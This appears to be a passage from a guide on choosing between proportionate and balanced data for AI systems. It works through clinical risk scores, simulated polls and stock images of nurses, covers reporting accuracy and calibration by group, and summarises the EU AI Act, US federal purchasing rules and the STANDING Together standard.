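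The evaluation data should come from later patients at the same hospital. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest first running high-stakes systems in shadow mode, where they make predictions but nobody acts on them. This also avoids a problem with testing a score already in use. If doctors act on high scores and save some of those patients, an accurate score will appear to have overstated the danger.

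The output should be the probability itself, with real differences between groups left in.

### A simulated opinion poll

A poll estimates a figure for the whole population, so the published result has to reflect each group's share of that population. Getting the mix of personas right is relatively easy, because developers can create equal numbers from every group to compare the groups, then apply survey weights to get the national figure.

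The personas' answers are a bigger problem. A simulation with 10,000 equally weighted personas has a standard error of at most 0.5 percentage points, but Kim and Cho's weighted estimates were off by about 14 to 17 points on average. Publishing only the standard error would therefore badly mislead readers.

Training or correction therefore needs real answers from every group, preferably as complete questionnaires. The developer should test the model against a real survey, ideally one carried out after the model's training cutoff, because the model may have memorised published results. If changing the weights barely reduces the error, as Jang and colleagues found, the developer should stop adjusting the mix and examine the answers. A pollster who already has around a thousand real responses may do better to use them directly.

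### Stock pictures of nurses

Suppose 88% of the nurses in a country are women. A library of 50 pictures of nurses would include six men if it matched the workforce and 25 if it were split equally between men and women. The better number depends on whether the pictures are for, say, an article about staffing or a campaign to recruit more men.

A library also differs from a single picture because customers search it for what they need, so coverage matters more than the ratio. Someone who wants a male nurse on a children's ward can't find one if all the men in the library are surgeons. For the same reason, the training data for an image generator should include women and men as both nurses and surgeons, so that a person's sex does not determine which uniform the generator gives them.

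When a user gives no preference, the generator needs a default, and its makers should publish it. For small sets, they should also fix the number of people from each group in advance, because if each picture were drawn at random with an 88% chance of showing a woman, 28% of ten-picture sets would have no men.

The evaluation should compare the pictures with both equal shares and workforce statistics, check combinations of attributes such as sex and race, and include prompts with a fixed answer, such as "pope".

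### What to report

Calculating an overall average always requires choosing how much weight to give each group. The table compares two models on the same test, first with the groups weighted 90/10, as in the town, and then with equal weights.

| Model | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Proportionate average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 75% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| Second | 92% | 88% | 91.6% | 90.0% |

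The first model makes fewer mistakes in the town, while the second is much better for group B. A developer who reports only one average has chosen between them for the reader. Readers can decide if the developer reports both averages, the result for each group and the number of cases each result is based on. For a diagnostic test, the group results should include sensitivity and specificity, so that other hospitals can calculate predictive values for their own patients.

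Developers should also report calibration by group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a model that gives all 1,000 residents of a town a 12% risk could be correct on average while overestimating the risk for one group and underestimating it for another.

| Group | Predicted to be ill | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| A (900 people) | 108 | 90 |
| B (100 people) | 12 | 30 |
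| Everyone | 120 | 120 |

The total is exactly right, but the model misses more than half of the illness in group B. The report should give the calibration intercept and slope for each group and, where a group is large enough, a plot of predicted against observed rates.

Readers also need to know where the data came from. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose questions under three headings:

- **Purpose:** Why did someone collect or create the data, and who or what is the target population? What is the AI system meant to do, and how will people use it?
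- **Sampling:** Did the collectors aim to mirror the population, cover its variety or pick typical examples? What method and procedure did they use, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it?
- **Evaluation:** Do the data represent the target population, or are they good enough for the aim? What are their known limits?

The evaluation measure should fit the chosen aim. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard advise against making a general claim that the data are representative. They also recommend monitoring the system in use, because nobody can foresee every change in the population.

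Few developers of health datasets publish this kind of information in a standard form. Heinke and colleagues found 260 documents that used one of five documentation formats, but only 18 described health datasets. They also compared the formats with STANDING Together, a set of recommendations for medical data. Healthsheet, the closest match, covered 29 of the 51 recommended pieces of information. None of the five formats covered what the dataset's creators had done to reduce bias, so a developer who fills in a standard form should add what they balanced, how and why.

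### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act, the US rules for federal purchases of AI and STANDING Together all deal with bias, but none of them sets a ratio between groups, whether equal or proportionate.

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the place and setting of that use.

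Article 10's wording about setting favours data that resemble the target population. But developers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, which may require extra cases from small groups. The article allows both, because a combination of datasets can meet its requirements. It also requires developers to state what they assume their data measure, which could expose a mistake such as using costs as a proxy for medical need.

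The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The later date would normally apply to a skin-lesion classifier. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

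Developers cannot balance or test data by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. Under the same amendment, they may use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers of other AI systems, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

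**US federal purchasing.** The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes historical accuracy, and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate private sales.

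The order objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The requirement is therefore clear for prompts with a fixed answer, but the order gives no target for an open prompt such as "a nurse".

Even workforce statistics require a judgement about which country's figures to use. The safest course is probably to let users choose the mix and to publish the default, because the neutrality principle allows judgements that users request or can see.

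*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for contracts. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for bias test results and the standing instructions that shape a model's answers.

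The instructions apply to language models, and agencies should use them as a guide for image and voice generators where feasible. They expire on 11 December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) reminded its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce both principles.

**STANDING Together** is a medical standard with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Alderman and colleagues present its 29 recommendations. Under these, creators of health datasets should describe who is in the data and what its limits are, and developers should test performance across groups, particularly those with worse health outcomes.

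The relevant groups depend on how the technology is used. Each group shares a characteristic known or suspected to be linked to unequal outcomes for that technology, such as skin tone for a lesion classifier. This definition favours coverage, because even a very small group may need enough cases for a reliable test.

The standard is voluntary, though regulators and funders may choose to make it compulsory. Alderman and colleagues accept that developers cannot always meet every recommendation. Those who miss one should document and explain the gap, and treat it as a source of uncertainty that could contribute to harm.
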